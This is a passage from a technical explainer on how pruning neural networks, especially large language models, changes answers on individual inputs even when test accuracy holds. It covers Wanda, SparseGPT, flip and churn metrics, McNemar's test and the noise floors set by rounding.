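# How pruning changes a neural network's behaviour on individual inputs

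## What pruning removes, and what test accuracy does not show

Pruning deletes parts of a trained neural network to make it smaller or reduce the computation it needs. A neural network passes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, through a series of layers to produce an output. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and pruning then changes some of them to zero or removes whole units along with all the weights they contain. The network before pruning is the parent, and the result is the pruned copy. Sparsity is the share of weights removed, so a copy at 90% sparsity keeps one weight in ten. Pruning is useful because large networks take up a lot of memory. A language model with 7 billion weights, for example, takes up roughly 13 gigabytes in half precision, according to Jamshidi and Shvets (2026), in *PALS*.

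Engineers usually judge a pruned copy by its test accuracy, the share of held-out examples it gets right. If the parent and the copy both score 90%, the copy passes. But equal scores don't show whether the two networks give the same answers to the same inputs.

### Probabilities, confidence and margin

An image classifier computes one score per class, and a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The class with the highest probability is the prediction, or top choice. Its probability is the network's confidence, and the gap between the first and second choices is the margin.

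Suppose the parent gives one photograph 0.48 for cat, 0.45 for fox and 0.07 for dog, and another photograph 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. Both predictions are "cat", but the margins are 0.03 and 0.84. If pruning moves 0.02 of probability from cat to fox in each, the first prediction becomes "fox" (0.47 against 0.46) and the second remains "cat". *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) measures the margin this way, as a difference of probabilities. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) uses the difference of log-probabilities, which gives about 0.06 and 2.71 for the same two photographs. Either measure is fine, but values from one can't be compared directly with values from the other.

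A language model makes the same kind of choice over a much larger set of classes. It assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in the text. In greedy decoding, the program appends the most probable token, feeds the longer text back in, and repeats. One changed token therefore changes the input to every later choice, whereas an image classifier processes each photograph separately.

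### Scoring, removing, retraining

In 1989, LeCun and colleagues used second derivatives of the training loss to estimate which weights could be removed from a network, and in 1993 Hassibi and colleagues refined the estimate. In 2015, Han and colleagues deleted the weights closest to zero, which takes far less computation. This method, called magnitude pruning, became the standard baseline.

Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021), in *Lost in Pruning*, set out the usual procedure for networks small enough to retrain:

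1. Train the network to completion.
2. Score each remaining weight. Under magnitude pruning the score is the weight's absolute value, $|W_{ij}|$.
3. Set the lowest-scoring share to zero, and keep a mask of ones and zeros that holds them there.
4. Retrain the surviving weights, with the original learning-rate schedule and for the original number of passes through the data.
5. Go back to step 2 until the copy is small enough.

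If each cycle removes 20% of the remaining weights, ten cycles leave $0.8^{10} \approx 0.107$ of the original weights, a sparsity of 89%. Liebenwein and colleagues cite the same sparsity for ResNet56, an image classifier, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Harder tasks allow less pruning. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko–Pastur Distribution* (2026) reports that a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, scores 85.11% on the thousand classes of ImageNet before pruning. After pruning and further training, it scores 83.37% at 50% sparsity and 78.01% at 70%. Step 4 also complicates any comparison with the parent, since retraining alone can change a network's answers.

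Deleting scattered single weights is unstructured pruning. Structured pruning deletes whole units: a filter in an image network (a small pattern detector that slides across the picture), a channel, an attention head, a layer. The simplest score for a filter is the sum of its weights' absolute values. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models*, write the output of a block as a sum over its components, each with a gate:

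$$y = \sum_k m_k\, f_k(X)$$

Here $X$ is the input, $f_k$ is one head or channel, and setting $m_k = 0$ removes that head or channel. The remaining weights form a smaller ordinary matrix, which standard hardware multiplies faster. *SpenseGPT* (2026) notes that, without further training, structured pruning tends to reduce accuracy more than unstructured pruning does.

### Pruning a language model in one pass

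Repeatedly retraining a model with billions of weights takes more compute than most people who prune one have. The usual alternative is one-shot pruning, a single pass over the finished model with no retraining. Plain magnitude pruning does badly without retraining. Frantar and Alistarh (2023) found in *SparseGPT* that on OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights, it preserved accuracy only up to 10% sparsity, and accuracy collapsed beyond 30%.

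Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, explain what goes wrong with a neuron that has two inputs, $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Magnitude pruning always deletes the smaller weight. But if the smaller weight multiplies a much larger input, deleting it does more damage to the output. Large language models do have such inputs, a few features about 100 times the typical size. The method of Sun and colleagues, Wanda, therefore scores a weight by its size times the size of its input:

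$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

The second factor is the square root of the sum of squares of input $j$ over all tokens in some calibration text, in their case 128 passages of web text. Wanda compares scores only among the weights that feed the same output, and deletes the lowest share for each output separately. It then recomputes the inputs to the next layer with the pruned weights in place. (Jamshidi and Shvets state the rule with the mean absolute input in place of this norm, so two programs that both go by "Wanda" may delete different weights.)

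Here is the score calculated by hand with invented numbers, for one output with four weights and a calibration text of two tokens, A and B.

| Input | Weight | Value on A | Value on B | Input norm | Magnitude score | Wanda score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 2 | −0.1 | 8 | 6 | 10 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | −0.3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

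At 50% sparsity, magnitude pruning deletes weights 2 and 4, while Wanda deletes weights 1 and 3. The parent outputs −1.16 on input A and −1.08 on input B. The magnitude-pruned copy outputs 0.54 and 0.72, both with the wrong sign. The Wanda-pruned copy outputs −1.70 and −1.80, which are closer to the parent's outputs but still too low.

SparseGPT, the method of Frantar and Alistarh, also adjusts the weights that survive. For each layer it looks for a mask $M$ and new weights $\widehat{W}$ that keep the layer's output on the calibration text as close as possible to the original:

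$$\min_{M,\,\widehat{W}} \; \lVert WX - (M \odot \widehat{W})X \rVert_2^2$$

Solving this exactly is infeasible for a large layer, so SparseGPT works through the columns of the weight matrix from left to right. When it deletes a weight $w_m$, it adjusts the weights further right in the same row to compensate. Hassibi's 1993 formula gives both the adjustment and the error that remains, $w_m^2/[H^{-1}]_{mm}$ with $H = XX^\top$. SparseGPT uses that error to pick which weights to delete. If one ignores correlations between inputs, the error reduces to the square of Wanda's score.

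In the example, suppose weights 2 and 4 survive. Changing weight 4 from −0.3 to −0.12 restores both outputs exactly, −1.16 and −1.08, but the repaired neuron still differs from the parent's on other inputs. For a third token with input values 2, 1, 0 and 1, where input 1 is unusually large, the parent's neuron outputs 1.2 and the repaired one outputs −0.22. Real calibration texts have far more tokens, so the fit is never exact and the failure is rarely this clear, but one-shot methods still guarantee only an approximate match with the parent, layer by layer, on text like the calibration text.

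By the usual yardstick the 2023 methods did well, at least on large models. Sun and colleagues averaged accuracy over seven tasks at 50% sparsity:

| Model | Parent | Magnitude | SparseGPT | Wanda |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-7B | 59.99 | 46.94 | 54.94 | 54.21 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 67.08 | 60.93 | 67.28 | 67.03 |

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Wanda and SparseGPT are still the standard one-shot methods in research. In *To Reason but Not to Stop*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) apply both to models that write out long chains of reasoning, and by default calibrate on reasoning the models generated themselves instead of web text. Jamshidi and Shvets keep Wanda's score but let each layer's sparsity differ from the target by up to five percentage points (45% to 55% for a 50% target). On LLaMA-2-7B, this raised mean accuracy over four benchmarks from 63.8% to 64.8%, compared with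 69.5% for the unpruned model.

In deployment, what gets pruned depends largely on the hardware. *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that one-shot methods work well only up to about 50% unstructured sparsity, and that at this level existing sparse routines for graphics processors run slower than ordinary dense multiplication. Jamshidi and Shvets, however, measured a 1.41-fold speed-up at 50% on one such processor, serving one request at a time, so the effect on speed depends on the routine and the workload. A compromise called 2:4 sparsity keeps at most two of every four neighbouring weights. NVIDIA's chips support it directly, but *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?* (2026) puts the maximum gain at a factor of two, and storing weights at lower precision (quantization) competes for the same savings. vLLM's *What is LLM Compressor?*, the documentation of a widely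 used compression tool, now warns that the tool has dropped sparse compression, including 2:4, for lack of hardware support and user interest.

Structured pruning has had more success. Many current language models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer holds many small subnetworks and a router sends each token to a few of them. In *REAP the Experts*, Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025) delete the lowest-scoring experts in one pass. For each token that reaches an expert, they multiply the router's weight for that expert by the size of its output, and the expert's score is the average of these products. Removing half the experts from two large models, Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi-K2, reduced accuracy on code generation by at most 2%.

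When there is money for training, the common recipe is to remove units and then distil, which means training the pruned copy to reproduce the parent's output probabilities. *ShortOPD* (2026) recommends distilling on text that the pruned copy generates, based on tests with models of 4 and 8 billion weights. *AutoCompress* (Liang, Taghibakhshi and colleagues, 2026) searches for an architecture that fits a limit on response time or memory, rather than a particular sparsity, and removes whole layers if necessary. Sparsity alone doesn't determine speed, since one of the candidate models was 35% slower than another with the same number of weights. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes a model cut from 120 to 74 billion weights by removing and narrowing experts, then distilled on 120 billion tokens. Its mean score over nine benchmarks fell from 57.58 to 54.74.

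### Equal accuracy, different answers

All of these results compare averages. A parent and a copy that are each right on 900 of 1,000 test items can differ in correctness on anywhere from 0 to 200 items. If $b$ is the number of items that only the parent gets right and $c$ is the number that only the copy gets right, then $b = c$ because the totals are equal. The models therefore differ on $2b$ items, and $b$ can't exceed 100 because the parent makes only 100 errors.

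| Case | Both right | Only parent right | Only copy right | Both wrong | Differ in correctness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same errors | 900 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Some shared errors | 860 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| No shared errors | 800 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 200 |

A flip is an item that goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Changed predictions include flips as well as items that both models get wrong in different ways. The first row has no flips, but with three or more classes, as many as 100 predictions could still have changed.

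A small drop in accuracy also leaves the number of flips uncertain. If the original model gets 900 of 1,000 items right and the pruned copy gets 890, the number of flips is between 10 and 210. The range is widest for a model that is right half the time, because every item could flip without changing the total. So the 0.05-point difference between LLaMA-2-70B pruned with Wanda and the original model could involve almost no flips or a great many. Dutta and colleagues found that compressed language models do produce changes that cancel out in this way.

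Perplexity, the other common measure for language models, has the same weakness. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability a model gives to the actual next token. If the parent gives two such tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, and the copy gives them 0.2 and 0.5, both models have a perplexity of about 3.16 on those tokens.

### Capability and distance

Dutta and colleagues distinguish measures of capability from measures of distance. Accuracy and perplexity measure capability, meaning how well the copy performs a task. Counts of flips and the KL divergence measure distance, meaning how far the copy is from its parent. The KL divergence is an average log-ratio between the two models' probability distributions, and it is zero when the distributions are identical. It can be calculated without the right answers because the parent's outputs serve as the reference.

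Closeness to the parent and accuracy can move in opposite directions. Suppose a copy corrects 60 of the parent's 100 errors and breaks 20 answers that were right. Its score rises from 900 to 940 out of 1,000, a clear gain in capability, but 80 answers have flipped between right and wrong. Felicio likewise warns that closeness to the parent and accuracy on tasks can diverge. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) examines whether closeness to the reference predicts which quantized models do better at coding, tool use or mathematics. Only a distance of zero establishes both that a copy behaves like its parent and that it is as accurate, and only for the inputs tested.

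Dutta and colleagues argue that a compressed model is meant to be a drop-in replacement for its parent, so distance from the parent is a better test than accuracy. This seems too strong as a general rule. NVIDIA trained its 74-billion-weight model further on using software tools and browsing the web because it wanted a good assistant for personal computers, and a buyer has little reason to care whether that assistant repeats the parent's answers. Oddly, though, current practice mixes the two measures. Liang and colleagues train their copies to minimise KL divergence from the parent, which is a distance, but then compare the results by benchmark accuracy.

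Distance from the parent matters to anyone who relies on its particular outputs. Felicio's examples are stored answers that a service reuses, regression tests between model versions, and speculative decoding, in which a fast draft model proposes tokens and the full model keeps those that match its own. Under greedy decoding, a proposed token is kept exactly when both models have the same top choice, so every disagreement slows generation.

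The clearest case is a system that engineers have already validated. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing Onboard Language Models for Space Robots under a Behavioral-Fidelity Requirement*, consider language models that interpret operators' commands aboard spacecraft. Engineers validate the full model on the ground, but the robot runs a compressed one. If compression raises both accuracy and KL divergence, Deng and colleagues count the result as an unvalidated change in behaviour. They study quantization, but the same argument applies to pruning.

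## Counting the answers that change

To count the answers that pruning has changed, an engineer runs the parent and the pruned copy on the same test items and stores both answers to each item. Everything except the weights should stay the same, including the prompts, the order of the requests, the numerical precision and the program that extracts an answer from the output. According to *Exact on Paper* (2026), reordering the requests to an unchanged language model flips 0.3% to 0.4% of answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and about 6% on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems.

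### The two-by-two table

Suppose the test has 10,000 items and the parent gets 75% of them right. Sorting the items by which model was right gives four counts:

| | Copy right | Copy wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parent right | 7,080 | 420 | 7,500 |
| Parent wrong | 380 | 2,120 | 2,500 |
| Total | 7,460 | 2,540 | 10,000 |

The copy loses 420 right answers and gains 380, so its accuracy is 74.6%, a drop of 0.4 points. The flip rate adds the losses $b$ and the gains $c$ instead of subtracting one from the other:

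$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{b+c}{N} = \frac{420+380}{10{,}000} = 8\%$$

If the parent answers B, the copy answers D and the right answer is A, the item stays among the 2,120 that both get wrong. To find such changes one has to compare the answers themselves. Say there are $w = 250$ of them. Then

$$\text{changed-prediction rate} = \frac{b+c+w}{N} = \frac{1{,}050}{10{,}000} = 10.5\%$$

In *Beyond Preserved Accuracy*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) measure label loyalty, the share of inputs on which the pruned copy predicts the same label as its parent. This is one minus the changed-prediction rate, or 89.5% here. They measured it on BERT, an early language model, in a task with three possible labels. Removing 45% of BERT's attention heads reduced accuracy from 84.5% to 80.9%, with a label loyalty of 87.8%. Distilling the pruned copy from its parent brought accuracy back to 84.2%, but loyalty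 rose only to 93.3%. About one prediction in fifteen still differed from the parent's, although accuracy was only 0.3 points lower.

An engineer can compute the changed-prediction rate and label loyalty on unlabelled inputs from the real application, because neither requires the right answers. However, both count a corrected error the same as a new one. The flip rate needs labels and leaves out $w$, the changes from one wrong answer to another, which is guaranteed to be zero only when there are two possible answers. Dutta and colleagues give two reasons for leaving it out: two models rarely produce the same wrong answer word for word in free text, and users may not care much which wrong answer they get. Including these changes would have raised their counts by 19% on HellaSwag (choosing the right ending for a passage), 41% on ARC (school science questions) and 43% on MMLU. The second reason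 doesn't hold everywhere, since mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit sign is more dangerous than mistaking it for a yield sign. All three measures also miss changes in confidence that leave the top choice in place.

The names need some care. Several papers use "flip" for any changed prediction, and by that definition the example has 1,050 flips.

### Testing the net change

Whether the loss of 0.4 points could be luck is a question for McNemar's test, the standard test for paired right-or-wrong results. It uses only the flips, because the other items contribute nothing to the difference in accuracy. If pruning had no overall effect on accuracy, each flip would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a fair coin. Among 800 flips one would expect 400 losses, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{800}/2 \approx 14.1$. The actual 420 is 1.4 standard deviations above that:

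$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}} = \frac{40}{\sqrt{800}} \approx 1.41$$

Chance alone would produce an imbalance at least this large, in one direction or the other, about 16% of the time. The accuracy loss is therefore not significant at the usual 5% level, and a 95% interval for the change runs from −0.95 to +0.15 points. (A test for two independent samples would give a $z$ of only 0.65, because it ignores the fact that both models answered the same items. With fewer than about 25 flips, exact binomial probabilities are safer than $z$.)

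But 800 answers did flip, and the test measures only the balance between losses and gains. More flips make a given net loss harder to detect. If the copy had lost 40 right answers and gained none, accuracy would have fallen by the same 0.4 points, but $z$ would have been $40/\sqrt{40} \approx 6.3$.

### Flips in compressed language models

Most later work on this subject starts from the 2024 study by Dutta and colleagues. They took five chat models, Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights and Yi with 6 and 34 billion, and compressed them with up to six quantization schemes at 8 or 4 bits. They then counted flips on seven tasks with short answers: MMLU, HellaSwag, two levels of ARC, PIQA (everyday physical reasoning), WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) and LAMBADA (predicting a missing last word). Accuracy usually stayed within one point of the parent's. Flips reached 13.6%.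 These are some of their results on MMLU, with changes in accuracy in points and the other columns in percent of all questions:

| Model and scheme | Accuracy change | Flips | Changed predictions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-70B, GPTQ 8-bit | −0.01 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Llama-2-70B, bitsandbytes 8-bit | −0.55 | 3.32 | 4.61 |
| Llama-2-70B, bitsandbytes 4-bit | −0.78 | 5.65 | 8.08 |
| Yi-6B, bitsandbytes 8-bit | 0.00 | 3.62 | 5.20 |
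| Llama-2-7B, SmoothQuant 8-bit | −2.36 | 13.62 | 20.93 |

(The paper's appendix quotes 4.6% and 8.1% as flips for the two bitsandbytes versions of Llama-2-70B. Those are the rates of changed predictions.)

GPTQ at 8 bits caused almost no flips on any model, so compression doesn't have to change many answers. Easier tasks had fewer flips. With bitsandbytes at 4 bits, 3.8% to 6.7% of answers flipped on PIQA and 5.7% to 10.9% on MMLU. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems for which the model writes out its working, an 8-bit version of Cohere's R+ model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, 69.522%, even though 12.4% of its answers had flipped.

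For pruning, Dutta and colleagues tested fewer models and tasks. On Llama-2-13B, they removed progressively more of the last layers and counted flips on MMLU. Accuracy barely changed, while flips rose almost linearly with the number of layers removed. As sparsity increased, Wanda produced the same pattern. With SliceGPT, which deletes rows and columns of the weight matrices, flips were already substantial at very low sparsity. They plot all three results as curves without giving exact counts. The curves show that flips rise before accuracy falls, but the percentages people usually quote from this study, such as 13.6%, are for quantized models.

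### Counts from 2026

Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, supply exact counts for a pruned model. They study Laya, a text model with 421 million weights that reads a question and picks one of several named options. They deleted some of its 28 layers, starting from the top and without retraining, and compared its choices with the parent's on 1,494 synthetic items:

| Top layers deleted | Accuracy (%) | Changed predictions |
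| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 87.3 | 0 |
| 6 | 87.2 | 11 |
| 8 | 86.9 | 36 |
| 10 | 85.5 | 76 |
| 14 | 43.3 | 838 |

Removing eight layers lowers accuracy by the equivalent of about six items but changes 36 predictions. These numbers are small, and for this model on these items, accuracy reflects the changes fairly well until about ten layers are removed. Which layers are removed matters more than how many, since deleting only the first layer changes 70% of the predictions.

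Deleting six layers from Laya changes 0.9% of its predictions on the kinds of item it was trained on, but 9.1% on 800 unfamiliar questions from ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag. Laya performs near chance on those public questions, so many of its answers to them were probably close to guesses before pruning. Still, counting changes only on familiar items would underestimate the rate on unfamiliar ones about tenfold.

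In July 2026 Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, proposed another summary of the two-by-two table. It concerns quantization only, with four language models of 3 to 8 billion weights at 8 bits down to 2. Their correctness agreement is the share of items that both models get right, 70.8% in the worked example. As with the number of flips, the two accuracies, $A_0$ and $A_1$, fix only a range for it:

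$$\max(0,\; A_0 + A_1 - 1) \;\le\; \text{agreement} \;\le\; \min(A_0,\, A_1)$$

If two models have accuracies of 75.0% and 74.6%, their correctness agreement, the share of items both get right, could be anywhere from 49.6% to 74.6%. The measure is awkward to use by itself, since two identical models that are right 60% of the time have a correctness agreement of only 60%. Rababah and colleagues take their highest agreement, 68.2% for Mistral-7B on ARC at 6 bits, to imply that 31.8% of decisions flipped, but that figure includes every item that both models got wrong. From their accuracies, 80.8% for the parent and 71.0% for the copy, the share of items that only one of the two models got right is $80.8 + 71.0 - 2 \times 68.2 = 15.4\%$.

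Even the 15.4% may not be due to quantization. Mistral-7B loses almost ten points on ARC at 8 bits but hardly changes between 8 and 4 bits, while Vicuna-7B gains more than ten points at 8 bits. Rounding to 8 bits normally changes very little, so the original models and their quantized copies were probably evaluated under different conditions.

Rababah and colleagues' best example of hidden change is Vicuna-7B on WinoGrande. The parent and its 6-bit copy both score 52%, but they are both right on only 29.4% of items, so 45.2% of items flip between right and wrong. However, WinoGrande questions have two options, so two models guessing independently would differ in correctness on half of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give), is about 0.1 here. Both models score close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the parent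 had little ability on this task for the copy to preserve.

### Why gains and losses nearly cancel

At first sight, most flips should be from right to wrong. A model that is usually right has more right answers that could change than wrong ones, and when a wrong answer to a four-option question changes, only one of the three other options is right.

Dutta and colleagues attribute the near balance to differences in margin. A slight shift in the probabilities changes only answers with a small margin, and margins are smaller on questions the model gets wrong. For Llama-2-70B on MMLU, the average margin is 0.76 when the answer is right and 0.43 when it is wrong. Wrong answers therefore change more often. Quantization to 4 bits with bitsandbytes changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones.

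Per 1,000 questions, the parent gets about 632 right and 368 wrong. In the copy, 32 of the right answers change and so become wrong. Another 49 answers change among those the parent got wrong, and the totals imply that about half of these become right. That is more than the one in three expected if the other options were equally likely, presumably because the right answer is often the model's second choice. With 32 right answers lost and 24 gained, accuracy drops by 0.8 points, although 81 answers have changed.

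In general, if the parent's accuracy is $A$, a share $r$ of right answers and a share $s$ of wrong answers change, and a share $q$ of the changed wrong answers become right, then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = (1-A)\,s\,q - A\,r$$

The two terms need not be equal. With the same three shares and a parent that is right 90% of the time, accuracy would fall by 3.8 points, though in practice the shares would be smaller on such an easy test because margins would be larger. The terms also differ when pruning does heavy damage. For example, magnitude pruning at 50% lowered LLaMA-7B's accuracy by 13 points.

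This account is less certain for pruning, because Dutta and colleagues checked it on a quantized model. Khan and Tiwari tested a related prediction on Laya. They fitted a straight line to how compression moves margins and used it to predict how many answers would change on items held out of the fit. The prediction was off by at most 1.1 percentage points when weights were rounded to fewer bits, but by as much as 9.0 when layers were deleted, units removed or weights zeroed. A small margin is still a reason to check an answer, but a large margin protects an answer less in a pruned model than the quantization results suggest.

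### Do flips matter if accuracy holds?

A pruned network that gets 420 answers wrong that the original got right, and 380 right that the original got wrong, is about as useful as the original to someone who only needs a high share of correct answers. Dutta and colleagues accept this when the real task closely resembles the benchmark. They describe flips as a warning sign that may or may not be accompanied by worse performance.

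*Displacement Is Not Direction* gives the objection more force. It rewrites the copy's score as the parent's score plus the number of flips times their direction:

$$A_1 = A_0 + \frac{b+c}{N}\,(2f-1), \qquad f = \frac{c}{b+c}$$

In the worked example $f$ is 0.475, so the 8% of flips produce a change of $0.08 \times (-0.05)$, or −0.4 points. A flip rate without $f$ doesn't determine whether the copy got better or worse. Across 28 quantized copies of one model and 41 of another, copies that agreed more often with the parent's top token scored higher on benchmarks, with rank correlations of 0.70 and 0.86, but badly damaged copies produced most of that relationship. Among the 17 and 16 copies closest to their parents, the correlations were −0.04 and 0.25, neither distinguishable from zero. These groups are small, so a modest relationship could have gone undetected. Felicio found a starker example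 in two pruned copies of Gemma-3-4B, which had nearly the same rate of changed tokens on GSM8K. Magnitude pruning had lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, while Wanda had raised it by 4.8.

Dutta and colleagues' evidence on the other side comes from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations that GPT-4 graded out of ten. Llama-2-70B scored 7.43, and its six quantized copies scored between 6.80 and 7.23, even though their accuracy on MMLU was within a point of the parent's. Among the larger models, copies with more flips on MMLU tended to score lower. This is suggestive, but the test included no pruned copies. The grading is also noisy. One copy of Llama-2-13B scored 0.35 higher than its parent, which Dutta and colleagues attribute to noise, while the 8-bit bitsandbytes copy of Llama-2-70B scored 0.37 lower, which they count as damage. All six copies of Llama-2-70B scored lower than the parent,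 but the parent had only one score, which may have been high by chance. Dutta and colleagues also read the answers and found the compressed models clearly worse, though they admit that this judgement is subjective.

The better reply to the objection is that accuracy on a benchmark may hold while something the benchmark doesn't score gets worse. In *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) pruned Mistral-7B to 50% sparsity with Wanda, and perplexity rose by only 3.5%. Yet on 41% of the questions where the original model had never given a stereotyped answer, the pruned model sometimes did. Multiple-choice scores can also miss losses in open-ended use. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) finds that pruned models may still pick the right answer from a list when they no longer produce it without the list.

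Individual answers matter too when people have come to rely on them. In *Smaller Models, Unexpected Costs*, Vallecillos-Ruiz, d'Aloisio and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3-8B and a 4-bit copy of it repair 525 faulty Java functions. The parent repaired 61 and the copy 58, but only 29 functions were repaired by both. The copy therefore failed on 32 functions that the parent repaired ($b$) and repaired 29 that the parent did not ($c$). Some of these differences may come from random sampling, as each model made ten attempts per function. The difference in totals is negligible by McNemar's test ($z \approx 0.4$). But 29 new repairs don't make up for 32 new failures if a team has already built workarounds for its model's known failures and has yet to discover the new ones. Such a team needs $b$ and $c$ reported separately, along with a list of the items counted in $b$.

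## Separating the effect of pruning from ordinary variation between models

A team that finds 10% of predictions changed after pruning doesn't know how many of those changes pruning caused. Two networks can also disagree because they started from different random weights, because one trained for longer, or because the hardware rounded the same calculation differently. The noise floor is the amount of disagreement between networks when no weights have been removed, and only disagreement above it is evidence that pruning had an effect. The right noise floor to use depends on how the team produced the pruned network.

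### Churn between networks trained the same way

Teams that regularly retrain a model and replace the old version have the same problem. *Launch and Iterate* (Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term "churn" for the expected share of inputs on which two models predict different classes.

$$\text{churn}(f_1, f_2) = \Pr_x\left[\hat{y}_1(x) \neq \hat{y}_2(x)\right]$$

Churn is the changed-prediction rate applied to any two models. If an old model is right 90% of the time and its replacement 91%, churn can be from 1% to 19%. At 1%, every disagreement is an improvement, and labelling ten of them is enough to show that the new model is better, but at 19% it takes almost 1,000. Cormier and colleagues point out that one can run both models on a very large unlabelled set and then label only the inputs on which they disagree. This also reduces the labelling needed to find out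 whether a pruned model is worse than the original.

Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, measured churn when the data, the architecture and the training recipe all stay the same. They trained each of several image classifiers ten times with different random seeds (the numbers that determine the initial weights, the order of the training examples and the random alterations made to them). All figures are percentages:

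| Data | Accuracy | Churn | Churn on items classified correctly | Churn on items misclassified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.0 | 5.7 | 2.6 | 53.8 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 87.2 | 14.3 | 5.9 | 70.4 |
| ImageNet | 76.0 | 15.2 | 5.9 | 44.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.3 | 26.8 | 11.4 | 68.8 |
| iNaturalist (species) | 61.0 | 27.0 | 9.5 | 54.3 |

Two unpruned ImageNet classifiers, each right 76% of the time, disagree on about one photograph in seven. If such a network is pruned during a new training run and then disagrees with an older unpruned one on 15% of photographs, the disagreement is not evidence that pruning changed anything.

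As with flips, accuracy gives only a range for churn. The upper limit is the sum of the two error rates, which is 48% for the ImageNet classifiers. ImageNet and CIFAR-100 have similar accuracies in the table, but churn is nearly twice as high on CIFAR-100.

To find out where churn comes from, Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained a smaller network on CIFAR-10 five times under each of several conditions. On CPUs, churn was 8.0% when everything varied, 7.9% when only the order of the examples was fixed, and 5.7% when only the initial weights were fixed. With both fixed, churn was zero on CPUs but 3.7% on graphics processors, where calculations aren't exactly repeatable and the weights of supposedly identical runs diverged within 100 training steps.

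*Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) describes training runs that were identical except for one weight in the first layer, which differed by the smallest amount a 32-bit number can express. Across repeated runs, this difference produced roughly as much variability in performance as any other source of randomness. The experiment concerns overall performance, so it doesn't contradict the finding of Bhojanapalli and colleagues that sharing initial weights reduces churn. But it does mean that fixing the random seed doesn't guarantee a repeatable network, and retraining a pruned copy carries the same risk.

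In *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (2018), Anil and colleagues treated the difference between two retrains of one model as the minimum to expect between any two versions of it. This is reasonable when every version trains from scratch, but not for one-shot pruning, where the copy keeps its parent's surviving weights and never trains again. Laya, the text model from the previous section, changed only 0.9% of its predictions on familiar items after losing six layers. With a minimum of 15%, almost any damage to a one-shot copy would look like noise. The minimum for such a copy is the variation in the parent's predictions when it is run twice on the same inputs.

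### Rounding and ties

The same model can give different outputs for the same input, because a computer rounds as it adds, and the result can depend on the order of the additions. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 keeps only eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. Adding 256 + 1 + 1 from left to right gives 256, because 257 rounds down to 256 both times. Adding the two ones first gives 258. Processors usually keep running totals at higher precision, which makes these errors much smaller but does not eliminate them.

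*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains why the order of addition can affect the output of deployed language models. To save time, the server processes several users' requests together and splits the work across many processor cores. A different batch size can change the order of addition, and if two tokens have nearly equal scores, the model may then choose the other one. This can happen even with greedy decoding, which involves no random sampling. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compares greedy outputs across 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. The outputs varied with the hardware setup, and calculating in 32 bits greatly reduced the variation.

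This floor varies by task. In the figures given earlier from *Exact on Paper*, it is well under 1% for multiple-choice questions but about 6% for mathematics problems with written working. A pruned copy that flips 6% of answers on such problems may therefore differ from its parent no more than repeated runs of the parent differ from each other.

Exact ties are a related problem. In bfloat16, scores between 16 and 32 are multiples of 0.125. If the parent's two leading tokens have true scores of 20.02 and 20.05, both round to 20, and the program picks one by an arbitrary rule, such as taking the token that comes first in the vocabulary. Suppose it picks the token with 20.02. If pruning then raises the other token's score to 20.07, that score rounds to 20.125, and the copy picks that token. The comparison counts this as a changed prediction, although the same token had the higher true score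 in both models.

Felicio found exact ties in score between the two leading tokens at 0.15% to 6.21% of steps, depending on the model and the text, with a median of 1.16%. Ties accounted for most of the changed tokens in the copies that differed least from their parents. For every analysis that involves margins, Felicio recomputed the scores with the model's last layer in 32 bits. This takes little extra compute and separates most tied scores, but it can't undo rounding in earlier layers. A change rate of 1% or 2% measured on 16-bit scores isn't worth interpreting without this step.

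### Comparing with an almost unchanged copy

Running the parent twice shows only the variation due to the computing conditions. To see how easily a small change to the weights alters the answers, one can make a copy whose weights differ very slightly from the parent's.

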